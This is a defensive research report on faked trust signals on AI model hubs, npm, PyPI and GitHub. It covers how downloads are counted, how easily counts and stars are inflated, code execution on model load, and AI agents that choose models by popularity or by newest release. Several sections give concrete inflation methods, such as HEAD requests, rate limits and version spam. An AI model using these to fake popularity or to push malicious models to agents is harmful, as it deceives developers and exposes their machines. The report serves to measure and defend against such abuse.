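# Fake popularity and misleading names on AI model hubs, and what package registry malware teaches about defending against them

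## What do people rely on when they choose a package or a model?

A package registry is a public service from which tools install software packages by name, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) treats choosing packages as a core engineering practice, since each one becomes part of the finished system along with everything it depends on in turn. A model hub is the same kind of service for AI models. Tools use a model's name to load its checkpoint, the saved files of the trained model, which are mainly its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its configuration. Anyone can open an account on these services and publish, mostly without prior review.

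Hugging Face is the largest hub. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public models there on 28 February 2026. By September there were more than 3 million, plus 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

That announcement concerned Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which has not gone through, so Hugging Face is still a separate company. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators clear it. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point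 for AI.

### From a name to running code

To install a package, a developer types a command that includes the package's name. The installer sends that name to the registry, gets back a list of versions, picks one (usually the newest compatible one) and downloads it. It then does the same for every package the first one needs, and every package those need. One typed name can bring in dozens of packages the developer has never heard of.

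Some of this code can run during installation. npm has traditionally run install scripts, which are short programs that a package's author includes for this purpose. Python's installer runs a package's own build code when the registry has no ready-made version for the machine. In those cases, the damage can happen before the developer opens any files. Otherwise, nothing runs until the developer's program imports the package.

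Loading a model looks much the same. The model's name has the form owner/model, where the owner part is a namespace that only one account can hold at a time. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) describe how a single call in the popular transformers library downloads several files from the model's repository, which can include Python modules as well as configuration and weights.

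Weights are just numbers and should be harmless, but for years people saved them as pickle, a Python format whose files can contain instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file, so the file's author chooses what code runs. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and cannot run code when opened. GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, stores weights and settings in a single file and does not use pickled Python objects.

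Loading a model can also run code on the user's machine by design. Some models have an architecture too unusual for a configuration file to describe, so their developers include Python code that builds it. The loading option trust_remote_code lets this code run with the same privileges as any other local Python program. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share is small, but their worked example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, so many people have had a legitimate reason to turn the option on. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the Python files are separate from the weights.

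Users can pin a package or model, which means requesting one exact version by its hash instead of whatever the name now points to. Pinning protects them from later changes, but not from choosing a bad package or model in the first place.

### How people choose

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 12 practitioners in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), recruited from among the most prolific contributors to Hugging Face. Almost all called popularity important. One took "lots of downloads" as a sign that a model was a good place to start. Another said popularity "usually goes side by side with maintenance and can indicate the quality". The practitioners also commonly picked models from big technology companies such as Google and Meta, so the owner's name influenced their choices. Ten complained of missing information about models,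 nine said models performed worse than claimed, and three raised security or privacy concerns.

Twelve people is a small sample, and heavy contributors may well choose more carefully than the average user. Besides reading the download counter, they described downloading a few candidates, fine-tuning them (training them further on their own data) and comparing the results. This is a sensible way to avoid a poor model, but it comes too late to protect them from a malicious one, because its code can run when they load it, even if they later reject the model.

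*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a guide to choosing models, treats a higher download count as a stronger sign that a model is "widely used and trusted by the community", but it also recommends looking at likes, trends and benchmark results.

Usage figures partly fit the interviews. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, report that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of all downloads. The hub had a little over two million models at the time, so that is about thirty models. More than 90% of models get 15 downloads a month or fewer. Kahana and colleagues write that most users default to the official release from a known developer. It is hard to tell how much of this concentration reflects people's choices, because download counts include automated retrievals, as Wu and colleagues note. A server that reloads the same model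 every night adds to the total without anyone making a decision.

In two studies, popularity was a poor guide to how well a model performs. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The correlation between download rank and performance never exceeded 0.27, and on easy and ambiguous examples it turned slightly negative once the researchers had fine-tuned every model on the same data. Kahana and colleagues evaluated more than 2,000 models and found rarely downloaded ones that beat the popular choice in every family they tried. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the best of these scored 96.0% on a set of maths problems, against 83.2% for the popular version. Some of that gap may come from picking the highest of many scores, or from training aimed at that kind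 of test, but the pattern held across four families and several tasks.

So popularity is a weak guide to quality. Neither study measured whether popular models are safer. They could be, since thousands of users may notice a problem that ten would miss, but this reasoning holds only if those users are real.

There is less evidence on how people choose packages. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that links perceived quality and community trust to stars and forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. A star is a bookmark that doubles as a public vote, and a fork is a copy someone makes to work on. The association between reputation and these counts does not establish that developers install a package because they see a high count.

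### How software chooses

AI systems now make some of these choices themselves, and an early one also relied on popularity. *HuggingGPT* (2023) describes a system in which ChatGPT assigned parts of a task to models on Hugging Face. To keep the prompt short, the system selected the models that matched the type of task, ranked them by downloads and gave ChatGPT only the top few to choose from.

That system is no longer in use, but the tools that agents use today still show popularity or sort by it. Hugging Face's official server for AI assistants lets them search the hub and shows titles, owners and download counts in the results. According to skills.sh's *hugging face cli*, a set of instructions for agents, the hub's command-line tool lists "top trending models" by default. One search tool for agents, hosted on Hugging Face, sorts by trending score by default and returns at most 20 results.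 The examples in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* sort by downloads and request five results.

An agent can get a better list than that from the leaderboard command documented in *hf cli*, which compares models by benchmark scores and so at least measures something about the model. But all these documents describe only what the tools return, so somebody should measure how often an agent simply takes the first result.

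Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, seem to choose packages differently. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) notes that they add dependencies without explicit instruction, and interprets earlier studies as suggesting that their preferences depend more on the underlying language model than on the tool or the prompt. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents mostly use the standard libraries for each programming language, such as react for TypeScript and numpy for Python. An agent that repeated the most common names from its training data would produce the same list without weighing any risk, so the study is generous in calling this behaviour "risk-conscious". Still, such an agent is harder to mislead with a fake download count, because it may never look at the count.

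An agent that works from memory may also request an old version with known flaws. *YUL* (2026) tests a tool that blocks outdated versions. With it, 39 of 42 affected runs with the Opus model ended on the latest release, as did 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. But if an attacker takes over a genuine publisher's account and releases a malicious version, that version becomes the latest, and an agent that always takes the newest release will choose it over earlier ones.

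### Which signals are worth believing

Names, download counts, likes and badges are trust signals, which are visible features that users take as evidence that an item is safe or good. In the economics of signalling, a signal is informative only if it costs a dishonest publisher more than an honest one, and the difference is large enough to make faking it unprofitable. Suppose that faking a popular-looking page costs $50 and the passwords on one victim's machine are worth $500. Dishonest publishers will then buy the popularity, and it will no longer help users tell good items from bad ones.

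Honest publishers get some signals without extra work when they make something useful. That meets half of the test, and the other half is how hard those signals are to fake.

| Trust signal | Cost to an honest publisher | Cost to a dishonest publisher | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing | Nothing for a lookalike; an account takeover for the exact namespace | High for an exact, familiar owner name; none for a resemblance |
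| Downloads | Nothing beyond a useful product | Automated requests | Low |
| Likes | Nothing beyond a useful product | A supply of accounts | Low, a little better than downloads |
| Trending rank | A burst of real interest | A short burst of fake attention | Low, since the faking need not last |
| Verified badge | Proof of control over its own web domain | Little for a new domain; a break-in for the real company's | Good for identity; silent on safety |
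| Account age | Waiting | Waiting, or control of somebody's old account | Moderate; it stops only the hasty |

The top row matters most because so many users go by the owner's name. Each namespace is unique, so nobody can publish as the real owner without getting into that owner's account. But this doesn't protect users who check only that a name looks right, and a fake OpenAI model caused alarm in May 2026.

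A badge would help such readers if it were common. Jiang and colleagues counted 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or about 3%, in data from 2022. A missing badge therefore means very little, since nearly every honest organisation lacks one.

Likes are less robust than they look. Wu and colleagues examined 967,002 models that were at least six months old and at least 300 MiB in size, and found that only 66,909 had two or more likes. A second like is enough to put a model in the top 7% of that group. Reaching the first page of a sorted list takes far more likes, but a user searching for a narrow topic may be comparing a handful of models with almost no likes between them.

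Comparing one popularity signal with another is of limited help in spotting fakes. Among those 66,909 models, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36. Many ordinary models have a lot of one and few of the other, so a mismatch is weak grounds for suspicion. A match doesn't prove much either, because someone who controls many accounts can use them to raise several figures at once.

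Documentation is also easy to fake. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. A copyist can reproduce in a few seconds what took an honest author real work. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes a good model, alters the code that comes with it, and uploads the result as an improved version.

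### The compromise rate

The useful measure of whether a defence works is the compromise rate, which is the number of machines or projects compromised, divided by a stated base such as installs or packages, over a stated period. Most published figures measure something else, and news reports usually give the number of malicious packages found. That number and the compromise rate can move in opposite directions, as in this invented registry.

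| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages published | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Malicious packages found | 200 | 900 |
| Machines compromised | 50,000 | 24,000 |
| Installs | 10 billion | 12 billion |
| Compromised machines per million installs | 5 | 2 |

Finds rose 4.5-fold while the compromise rate fell by 60%. In the second year the registry's scanners caught more of the malicious packages, and sooner, so the average one reached 20 machines instead of 50. Reported alone, the 900 finds would have looked like a crisis. In a real registry nobody knows the number in the first row, and the third is usually an estimate from partial data, so the number of finds is often the only reliable figure.

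Better detection is one distortion to check for, because it raises the number of known attacks even when attacks are no more common, and it can do the same to the number of known victims.

As a registry gains packages and users, incidents also increase each year even if the level of danger stays constant, which is the reason to divide them by a base such as installs or projects. But changes in the base can distort the rate. If companies set their build servers to reinstall everything each night, installs may triple while the number of people stays the same. The rate per install would then drop by two thirds though nobody is any safer, while the rate per project would not change.

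The hardest distortion to see occurs when attackers switch methods. Suppose a registry bans typosquatting, which is publishing under a name close enough to a known one to be mistaken for it, and the number of typosquats falls to zero. If the same attackers turn to account takeover and reach as many machines as before, a count of typosquats will make the ban look like a complete success. Only a compromise rate that covers every method will show that nothing has improved.

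## How are downloads, likes and trending rank counted, and how easily can they be raised?

Downloads are the easiest of these trust signals to raise, because Hugging Face counts a request to its servers as a download even if nobody receives a model. Likes are harder to fake, and trending rank appears to follow recent likes.

### What counts as a download

A model repository can hold dozens of files, so counting every file transfer would record one person's download many times. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company avoids this by counting only requests for certain files in each repository, called query files.

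The server adds one to a repository's download count each time a program requests one of its query files. By default, these are config.json, the model's configuration file, and a few similar files. Every web request for a query file counts, including GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which return only details such as its size.

Libraries that load models can set their own query files. For the nemo library, every file ending in .nemo counts. For diffusers, an image generation library, the hub counts an index file plus any weight files at the top level of the repository, to include people who download those by hand. GGUF files belong to no single library, so all of them count. Someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF versions of a model therefore adds ten downloads.

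This was the wording in October 2024. The rule still seems to apply, since a user summarising the documentation in June 2026 described the same rule in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

The rule works as intended for honest users, because loading a model of several hundred gigabytes through the usual library adds only one download, no matter how many files hold the weights. But a HEAD request for config.json also adds one download, without transferring any part of the model.

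Real downloads can also go uncounted. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that people were downloading the model's weights but the count wasn't rising. The developer then added an unrelated dummy config.yaml, and requests for that file did count. In another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, the owner of two models stuck at zero got the counter working by removing a library tag. Download counts, whether low or high, are therefore weak evidence of how many people use a model.

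### Downloads without people

Most of the excess probably has innocent causes, such as automated testing. Software projects commonly test every code change on a machine with nothing stored on it, so the machine has to download any model the test needs. A project that runs such a test 50 times a day adds 1,500 downloads a month without anyone using the model.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) adds that small models with unusual architectures may get extra downloads from testing, because one such model can be used to test support for every model of the same design.

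The hub itself has added to download counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub* (jodiak), the owner of a private model asked why it showed 11 downloads when they had only looked at its page. A staff member replied that the hub's own service for trying out models was raising the counter, and offered to see whether the company could exclude those loads.

These automated requests can add up to very large counts. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search, or about 85 downloads a second. In *Report* (llama-anon), a user flagged a model showing 758 million downloads in a single month and asked whether the counter was broken.

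### How little traffic a fake surge needs

The fake OpenAI model of May 2026 had about 244,000 counted downloads in 18 hours, an average of about 3.8 requests a second.

Hugging Face limits how quickly anyone can request files. According to its *Hub Rate limits*, the limit in September 2025 for visitors who had not logged in was 3,000 requests per five minutes for each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). At 3.8 requests a second, a computer makes about 1,130 in five minutes, or 38% of that limit, so one ordinary computer could have produced the whole count without an account.

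The surge would have taken little effort to fake under the documented rule, but that doesn't establish who sent the requests. Some may have come from victims, researchers or security scanners.

The figure was also suspiciously large for a new model. Lambert and Brand tracked how quickly popular models gain downloads after release. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-ranked model in their reference group had about 24,000 downloads after a week. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba's widely used Qwen family, had 166,000. A model from an unknown publisher that passes both within a day deserves a closer look, though genuinely popular models can also grow quickly. DeepSeek OCR reached 302,000 downloads in its first week.

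The hub counts dataset downloads differently. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all files that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. One address could therefore add at most 216 downloads in 18 hours, so reaching 244,000 in that time would take about 1,130 addresses working throughout.

Merging repeat requests from the same address makes faking downloads more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because attackers can rent more addresses. It can also undercount downloads for honest publishers, since an entire office or university behind one shared address may count as one user. Hugging Face already merges repeat requests for datasets but has documented no equivalent for models. It presents the rule as a way to avoid counting one person several times and does not mention fraud.

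### What an outsider can check

A publisher on a paid team plan can see daily downloads for its own repositories, but Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says these figures are "not deduplicated by user". To count separate users, the publisher needs a log of individual requests, which Hugging Face sells only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. The log distinguishes GET from HEAD requests and replaces each user or address with a scrambled code, so the publisher could quickly tell if a count came from a handful of machines.

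But an organisation gets logs only for its own models. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's model cannot see its logs, and a dishonest publisher has no reason to share them. The public gets two download totals for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time.

Even the all-time total can fall. In June 2026 a user who recorded it daily posted figures on the company's forum for three recent models:

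| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

Another user suggested possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a change to the counting rule and a bug, but stressed that only Hugging Face could tell which was right. Hugging Face staff replied that it was "a known issue" and that the team was working on it. That sounds more like a fault than a deliberate clean-up, but it doesn't confirm the cause. When estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next, a negative result is best treated as a revision to the count.

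### How package registries count

npm's rule is just as simple. In 2014, npm's *numeric precision matters* described the registry's statistics as "naïve by design": npm counts every successful response that delivers a package file. This includes build servers, robots that download every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are servers that keep their own copy of the registry.

npm gave two reasons for leaving the robots in. Filtering them is hard and never fully accurate, and some packages exist for automated use, so their authors want to see that traffic. Both are reasonable if the count is a rough guide to popularity, which is how npm told people to use it. They are less comforting if people use it to judge whether a package is safe.

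In 2026, researchers at the security company Tenable tested npm's download counter by repeatedly requesting a test package's file from an office laptop. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that this added 17,000 downloads in about an hour, or 4.7 a second, which is faster than the rate needed for the fake OpenAI model's count. An independent developer, Andy Richardson, had used the same weakness in 2021 to give an unused package nearly a million downloads in a week.

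Tenable also found that a publisher can raise a package's download count by releasing many versions, because mirrors and scanners download each new one. npm had pointed out in 2014 that a mirror downloads each version only once, which limits how much it inflates the count, but a publisher can release as many versions as it likes. Tenable's three test packages gained an average of 136, 142 and 158 downloads per version with no real users.

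The package with the highest figure had an install script that changed in every version. Tenable attributes this to security scanners examining such packages more, which is plausible, but one package of each kind is weak evidence. If so, the tools that look for malware also make it look more popular. The real attack that prompted the tests involved a package called ambar-src, whose 724 versions received around 50,000 downloads, or about 70 each. That is half of what Tenable's own packages received per version, but it was enough to make a package a few days old look established.

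PyPI doesn't show download counts on package pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that frequently changing numbers don't work well with cached web pages, and that the counts are "highly inaccurate". The installer's local cache lowers the counts, while unofficial scripts and attempts at inflation raise them.

PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets* describes a table of its download logs that anyone can search. Hugging Face gives outsiders much less download data.

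PyPI Stats, a website run by the Python Software Foundation, turns those logs into totals and leaves out known mirrors. It recognises the common mirroring program bandersnatch by the name the program sends with each request. This works for programs that send their real names, but someone inflating a count can send a different one, so this kind of filter gives little protection against fraud.

| Service | What adds one download | Repeated requests | Robots and mirrors |
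|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models | A GET or HEAD request for a query file | Each one counts | No documented filter |
| Hugging Face datasets | A request for any file | One per address per five minutes | No documented filter beyond the merging |
| npm | A successful delivery of the package file | Each one counts | Included on purpose |
| PyPI | An entry in the public download logs | No documented merging | PyPI Stats leaves out known mirrors |

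Lambert and Brand note that meaningful traffic can flow through ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, and that Hugging Face's figures include none of it. Adding the two hubs' totals would make sense only if both counted the same thing.

### How researchers clean the figures

Researchers who use hub downloads to measure adoption have to deal with this noise. Longpre and colleagues had the best data, because several of them work at Hugging Face and the team could use its internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The 200-download cutoff removed 55% of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads, leaving 851,000 models.

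The first step, counting each user once a day, probably had a far larger effect. Longpre and colleagues were left with 2.2 billion downloads for the period from June 2020 to August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports a raw count of 36.45 billion for the top 50 publishers as of 1 October 2025, or 80.22% of all downloads. That implies a total of about 45 billion. By this estimate, the first step removed roughly 95% of downloads.

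The estimate is rough, because the two totals have different end dates and may not cover exactly the same models. It means that the public counter mostly counts repeat downloads, not that 95% of downloads are fraudulent. If a company loads a model on a hundred servers in one day, or a busy test system downloads it a hundred times, those hundred downloads would count as one after repeats are removed.

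For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues also used a second filter, which counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that old models keep collecting automatic downloads long after people have moved to better ones. The filter is sensible for studying adoption, but it doesn't help against fake models, which do their damage in their first hours or days.

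Lambert and Brand had no request logs, so they looked for abnormal spikes in the daily download counts of about 1,500 language models. They used the interquartile range, which is the distance between the top and bottom of the middle half of the values. If the middle half of a model's daily counts runs from 1,000 to 1,400 downloads, the range is 400. In the usual form of the test, with Lambert and Brand's multiplier of 2.5, any day above 1,400 + 2.5 × 400 = 2,400 downloads would count as an outlier.

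The paper does not report what share of downloads this method removed, and it applies the method only to data up to July 2025. The method can miss slow, steady inflation, which raises the middle half of the values along with the rest. It is also less reliable for new models, because they have no history to compare with and an honest launch also looks like a spike.

A minimum download count can also fail to filter out spam. When Lambert and Brand counted new models built on older ones, they included only those with more than five lifetime downloads, but a wave of spam in June 2024 still got through and distorted that month's figures.

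They defend using the data for their own purpose because other measures of use show the same trends. That is reasonable for judging whether Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama models, since the totals run to hundreds of millions and a few fakes make no difference. It is little help in judging whether a model uploaded yesterday has any real users.

### Likes and trending rank

An account can like a repository only once, so a thousand fake likes require a thousand accounts, which is harder than sending a thousand requests from one laptop. But basic accounts are free, and GitHub stars have been sold for years. Hugging Face limits how often users can take certain actions, such as creating repositories or posting comments, but it does not publish those limits or list likes among its examples.

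Someone with a little over five thousand accounts could match the likes of one of the most downloaded models on the hub, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 5,156 likes and 1.55 billion downloads according to The AI Wire. This gap fits the weak correlation between likes and downloads. Only one model appears in the top 25 for both, partly because new and exciting models collect likes within weeks while small, useful ones collect downloads for years.

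Less is known about how trending rank is calculated. Hugging Face gives every model a number called trendingScore, which *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes as the company's measure for ranking models on its website. The best clue to how it works comes from Sylvain Lesage of Hugging Face, who published a daily record of the top 20 trending models, datasets and apps. Lesage writes that the list reflects the likes users gave in the last week, and warns that some people "might also be tempted to generate fake likes".

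Nothing more about the ranking is documented, and it may have changed since Lesage described it. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models*, a user asked whether recent downloads or updates also matter. The only answer came from another user, who guessed that the formula was "probably not publicized".

If likes from the last week do decide the ranking, a faker needs far fewer accounts than the all-time totals suggest. An older model with thousands of likes may have gained only a handful this week, and a new model needs to beat only that handful to rank above it. Real users who then find the new model on the trending page may like it too, which would keep it there after the fake likes stop.

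Lesage's record includes each model's rank, its likes in the past week and its downloads in the past month, so researchers could test how closely rank follows recent likes. The record does not show whether Hugging Face gives less weight to likes from new or suspicious accounts, which matters more for how easily someone can fake a place on the list.

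## What did bought stars and inflated counts do on code platforms?

GitHub is the best place to study fake popularity, because a public archive records which account starred which project, and when. He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched that archive for fake stars, meaning stars from bought or automated accounts, and found six million suspected ones between July 2019 and December 2024 (*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, 2024). Most of the projects that received them in bulk seem to have been malware. There is less evidence that the stars brought in victims. The clearest cases of fake popularity reaching real users come from a smaller service, where a high download count moved an item up the search results.

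### What fake popularity costs

In July 2024, He and colleagues searched the web for sellers and found prices from $0.10 to $2.00 a star. Most sellers had a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars, and several promised delivery within hours. The average campaign in the study had about 205 fake stars, which would have cost between $20 and $410.

Some project owners get fake stars without buying them, by joining groups whose members star each other's projects or by offering gifts in exchange for stars. GitHub's rules forbid both practices, and He and colleagues count the resulting stars as fake.

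There is no public evidence of a similar market for likes or downloads on Hugging Face or any other model hub. People who want to fake popularity there may not need a seller, since download requests and basic accounts are free. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because nobody seems to have searched a hub's likes as thoroughly as He and colleagues searched GitHub's stars.

### How the detector works

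The archive held 326 million stars, and He and colleagues built a tool called StarScout to search them for two patterns. They reasoned that a seller either creates throwaway accounts for each order or reuses the same accounts for many customers, who all expect quick delivery, and that both methods leave traces.

StarScout treats an account as a possible throwaway if it starred exactly one repository and did at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Many honest people also fit this description because they sign up, star a friend's project and never come back. StarScout therefore ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them starred the same repository. The threshold is 50 because star sellers commonly set that as their minimum order.

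To find reused accounts, StarScout looks for groups that star the same repositories at about the same time, which He and colleagues call lockstep behaviour. They require a group to contain at least 50 accounts (*n*) and 10 repositories (*m*), and each repository must have received stars from at least half of the 50 accounts (*ρ* = 0.5) within some 30-day period (*Δt*).

The 30 days can fall at a different time for each repository, so the rule still works if a seller serves one customer in March and another in May. It also works if the seller sends a different selection of accounts to each customer, as long as each selection includes at least half the pool. A seller could easily avoid a rule that required all 50 accounts every time.

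Finding every such group would take far too much computing, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts with a few repositories, finds the period and the accounts that fit them best, and keeps adjusting both to make the group larger. It is fast but can miss groups.

StarScout attributed 1.06 million stars to throwaway accounts and 4.93 million to groups of accounts acting in lockstep. These roughly six million stars went to 26,254 repositories. Many of the owners probably did nothing wrong, because fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal.

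He and colleagues therefore added a filter to find the repositories that had really benefited. A repository passed if fake stars made up more than 10% of its all-time total and if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars and they made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The filtered star count is the better estimate of how many stars somebody bought or arranged.

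### How far to trust it

He et al. tested StarScout on a malware network that the security company Check Point had already documented. StarScout found 688 of the network's 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). It therefore catches most of a large, organised campaign, though it may do worse with small or careful ones.

It is harder to tell how many of the flagged repositories are innocent, because nobody outside GitHub can prove that a star is fake. He et al. tested this indirectly, reasoning that if the flagged repositories and accounts were involved in abuse, a larger share of them should have disappeared from GitHub than of a random sample. By January 2025, a larger share had disappeared.

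| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.03% | 3.54% |
| Everything StarScout flagged | 70.05% | 18.77% |
| Those that passed the filter | 90.42% | 57.07% |

The random sample consisted of repositories with at least 50 stars and accounts that had starred them, so the comparison is fair. But the figures don't distinguish repositories that GitHub removed from those their owners deleted. GitHub would also remove malware whose stars were all genuine, so a high removal rate is better evidence that the repositories were bad than that their stars were fake.

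Even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, He and colleagues point out, about 180 innocent repositories would be on the list. If all 180 were among the 1,783 listed repositories still online, one in ten of those would be innocent. A programming course that told its students to open an account and star the teacher's project could trigger the throwaway rule. The researchers don't think StarScout's evidence is enough to punish anyone, and they avoid naming projects that aren't obviously malicious. GitHub could check further, because it has private data such as IP addresses.

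Other researchers have adopted the tool anyway. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), which classifies types of abuse on GitHub, uses StarScout to detect fake stars.

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) applies a simpler test to frameworks for building AI agents. It flags a star if at least two of three things are true: the account is new, its profile is empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the repository gained 50 or more. New accounts usually have empty profiles, so an honest newcomer can easily meet two of the conditions. For one of the most-flagged frameworks, most of the suspicious stars came from accounts created the same day they starred it. A seller could have created those accounts, or a popular video could have sent beginners to GitHub for the first time. The paper acknowledges that a genuine viral trend can produce the same bursts.

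### What the stars promoted

Fake stars began to increase in 2022 and surged in 2024. They never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they went to a large share of the repositories that looked popular. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had fake star campaigns, or 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. A small share of stars could reach so many repositories because 50 stars is a low threshold and the most popular projects collect thousands of genuine stars.

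He and colleagues conclude that most of the campaigns promoted malware, but they had to infer this for the 90% of repositories that were already gone, because the archive keeps repository names but not files. Many of the names advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, with words such as "crack", "hack" and "wallet", and similar repositories that were still online often contained malware. Some of the missing repositories may have disappeared because of copyright complaints, though He and colleagues doubt that this explains most of them. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable, but nobody knows the exact percentage.

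Researchers could read the files in the surviving repositories. He and colleagues examined a random sample of 299 ordinary ones and classed 31.1% as spam or phishing, meaning they tricked people into downloading something harmful or were otherwise junk. One malicious repository had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. It looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

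Another repository looked like a machine learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. More than a year later, it still had 175 of its 197 fake stars. A check at publication would have missed the malware, and so would anyone who downloaded the project early and recommended it to others.

AI projects were prominent among the apparently legitimate repositories. Many were code for academic papers or startup products. Investors sometimes treat stars as a sign of a promising product, so even a startup that means no harm has a reason to buy them.

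*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* calls AI the largest non-malicious category, but this depends on how the sample was put together. The sample combined all 78 repositories that had reached GitHub's trending page, all 229 that were linked to published packages, and a random 299 of the others. AI projects made up 16.6% of the combined set and tutorials 12.1%. Among the random 299, which represent the great majority of surviving repositories, tutorials came first with 20.4% and AI had 15.1%. Scaling up the random sample to match its true share puts tutorials slightly ahead, at roughly 310 repositories to 280, but the margin of error is large enough to call it a tie. AI was clearly first only among the 78 trending repositories, with 25.

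The 78 repositories that reached the trending pages were 0.42% of all those with fake-star campaigns. He et al. take this as a sign that GitHub's trending algorithm filters out most superficial popularity. That may be right, but the archive of trending pages covered only five programming languages, and a campaign of 100 stars may be too small to trend.

Few of the campaigns reached package registries either. The 229 repositories with links to packages accounted for 738 packages, about 70% of which had no other package depending on them. Socket, a security company that worked with He and colleagues, checked two million lists of the components in its customers' software and found a match in 283, or about one in 7,000. The typical victim of a fake star campaign was therefore probably someone who downloaded a cheat or a cracked program directly from GitHub, rather than a company that installed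 a package.

### Do fake stars attract real ones?

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars bring in genuine ones. They used a panel autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each repository's real stars in a given month from the real and fake stars it gained earlier. Their preferred version compares each repository with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between repositories, such as a better-known owner.

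The star counts are on a logarithmic scale, so each coefficient gives the percentage change in this month's real stars for a 1% change in an earlier count. A coefficient of 0.074 means that doubling last month's fake stars is associated with about 5% more real stars this month (2^0.074 ≈ 1.05).

| Earlier stars | Coefficient | Change in this month's real stars if the earlier count doubles |
|---|---|---|
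| Real, last month | 0.364 | +29% |
| Real, two months ago | 0.148 | +11% |
| Real, all before that | 0.097 | +7% |
| Fake, last month | 0.074 | +5% |
| Fake, two months ago | 0.029 | +2% |
| Fake, all before that | −0.045 | −3% |

Fake stars are associated with a small gain for under two months and a small loss after that. The gain in the second month is uncertain, because He and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero when they extended the model to look back four to six months.

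The model does not prove that fake stars cause either effect. He and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced, short-sighted maintainer, who might both buy stars and run a project that loses people's interest. Those failings, rather than the fake stars, would then explain the loss.

This looks like a poor deal for a startup, but it may suit an attacker who needs a repository to look popular for only a day and so avoids the long-term harm. Among the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days.

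But the model doesn't show that such an attacker gains anything. It requires several months of history for each repository, so it leaves out the ones that vanished within days. It uses only 12,738 monthly observations, fewer than the number of repositories with campaigns. It also predicts stars, while an attacker wants downloads. Suppose a link in a video sends 1,000 people to a fake game cheat. The stars help the attacker if they persuade more of those people to run the file, even if they attract no one else, and a monthly count of real stars would not measure that.

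### Two experiments that found no effect

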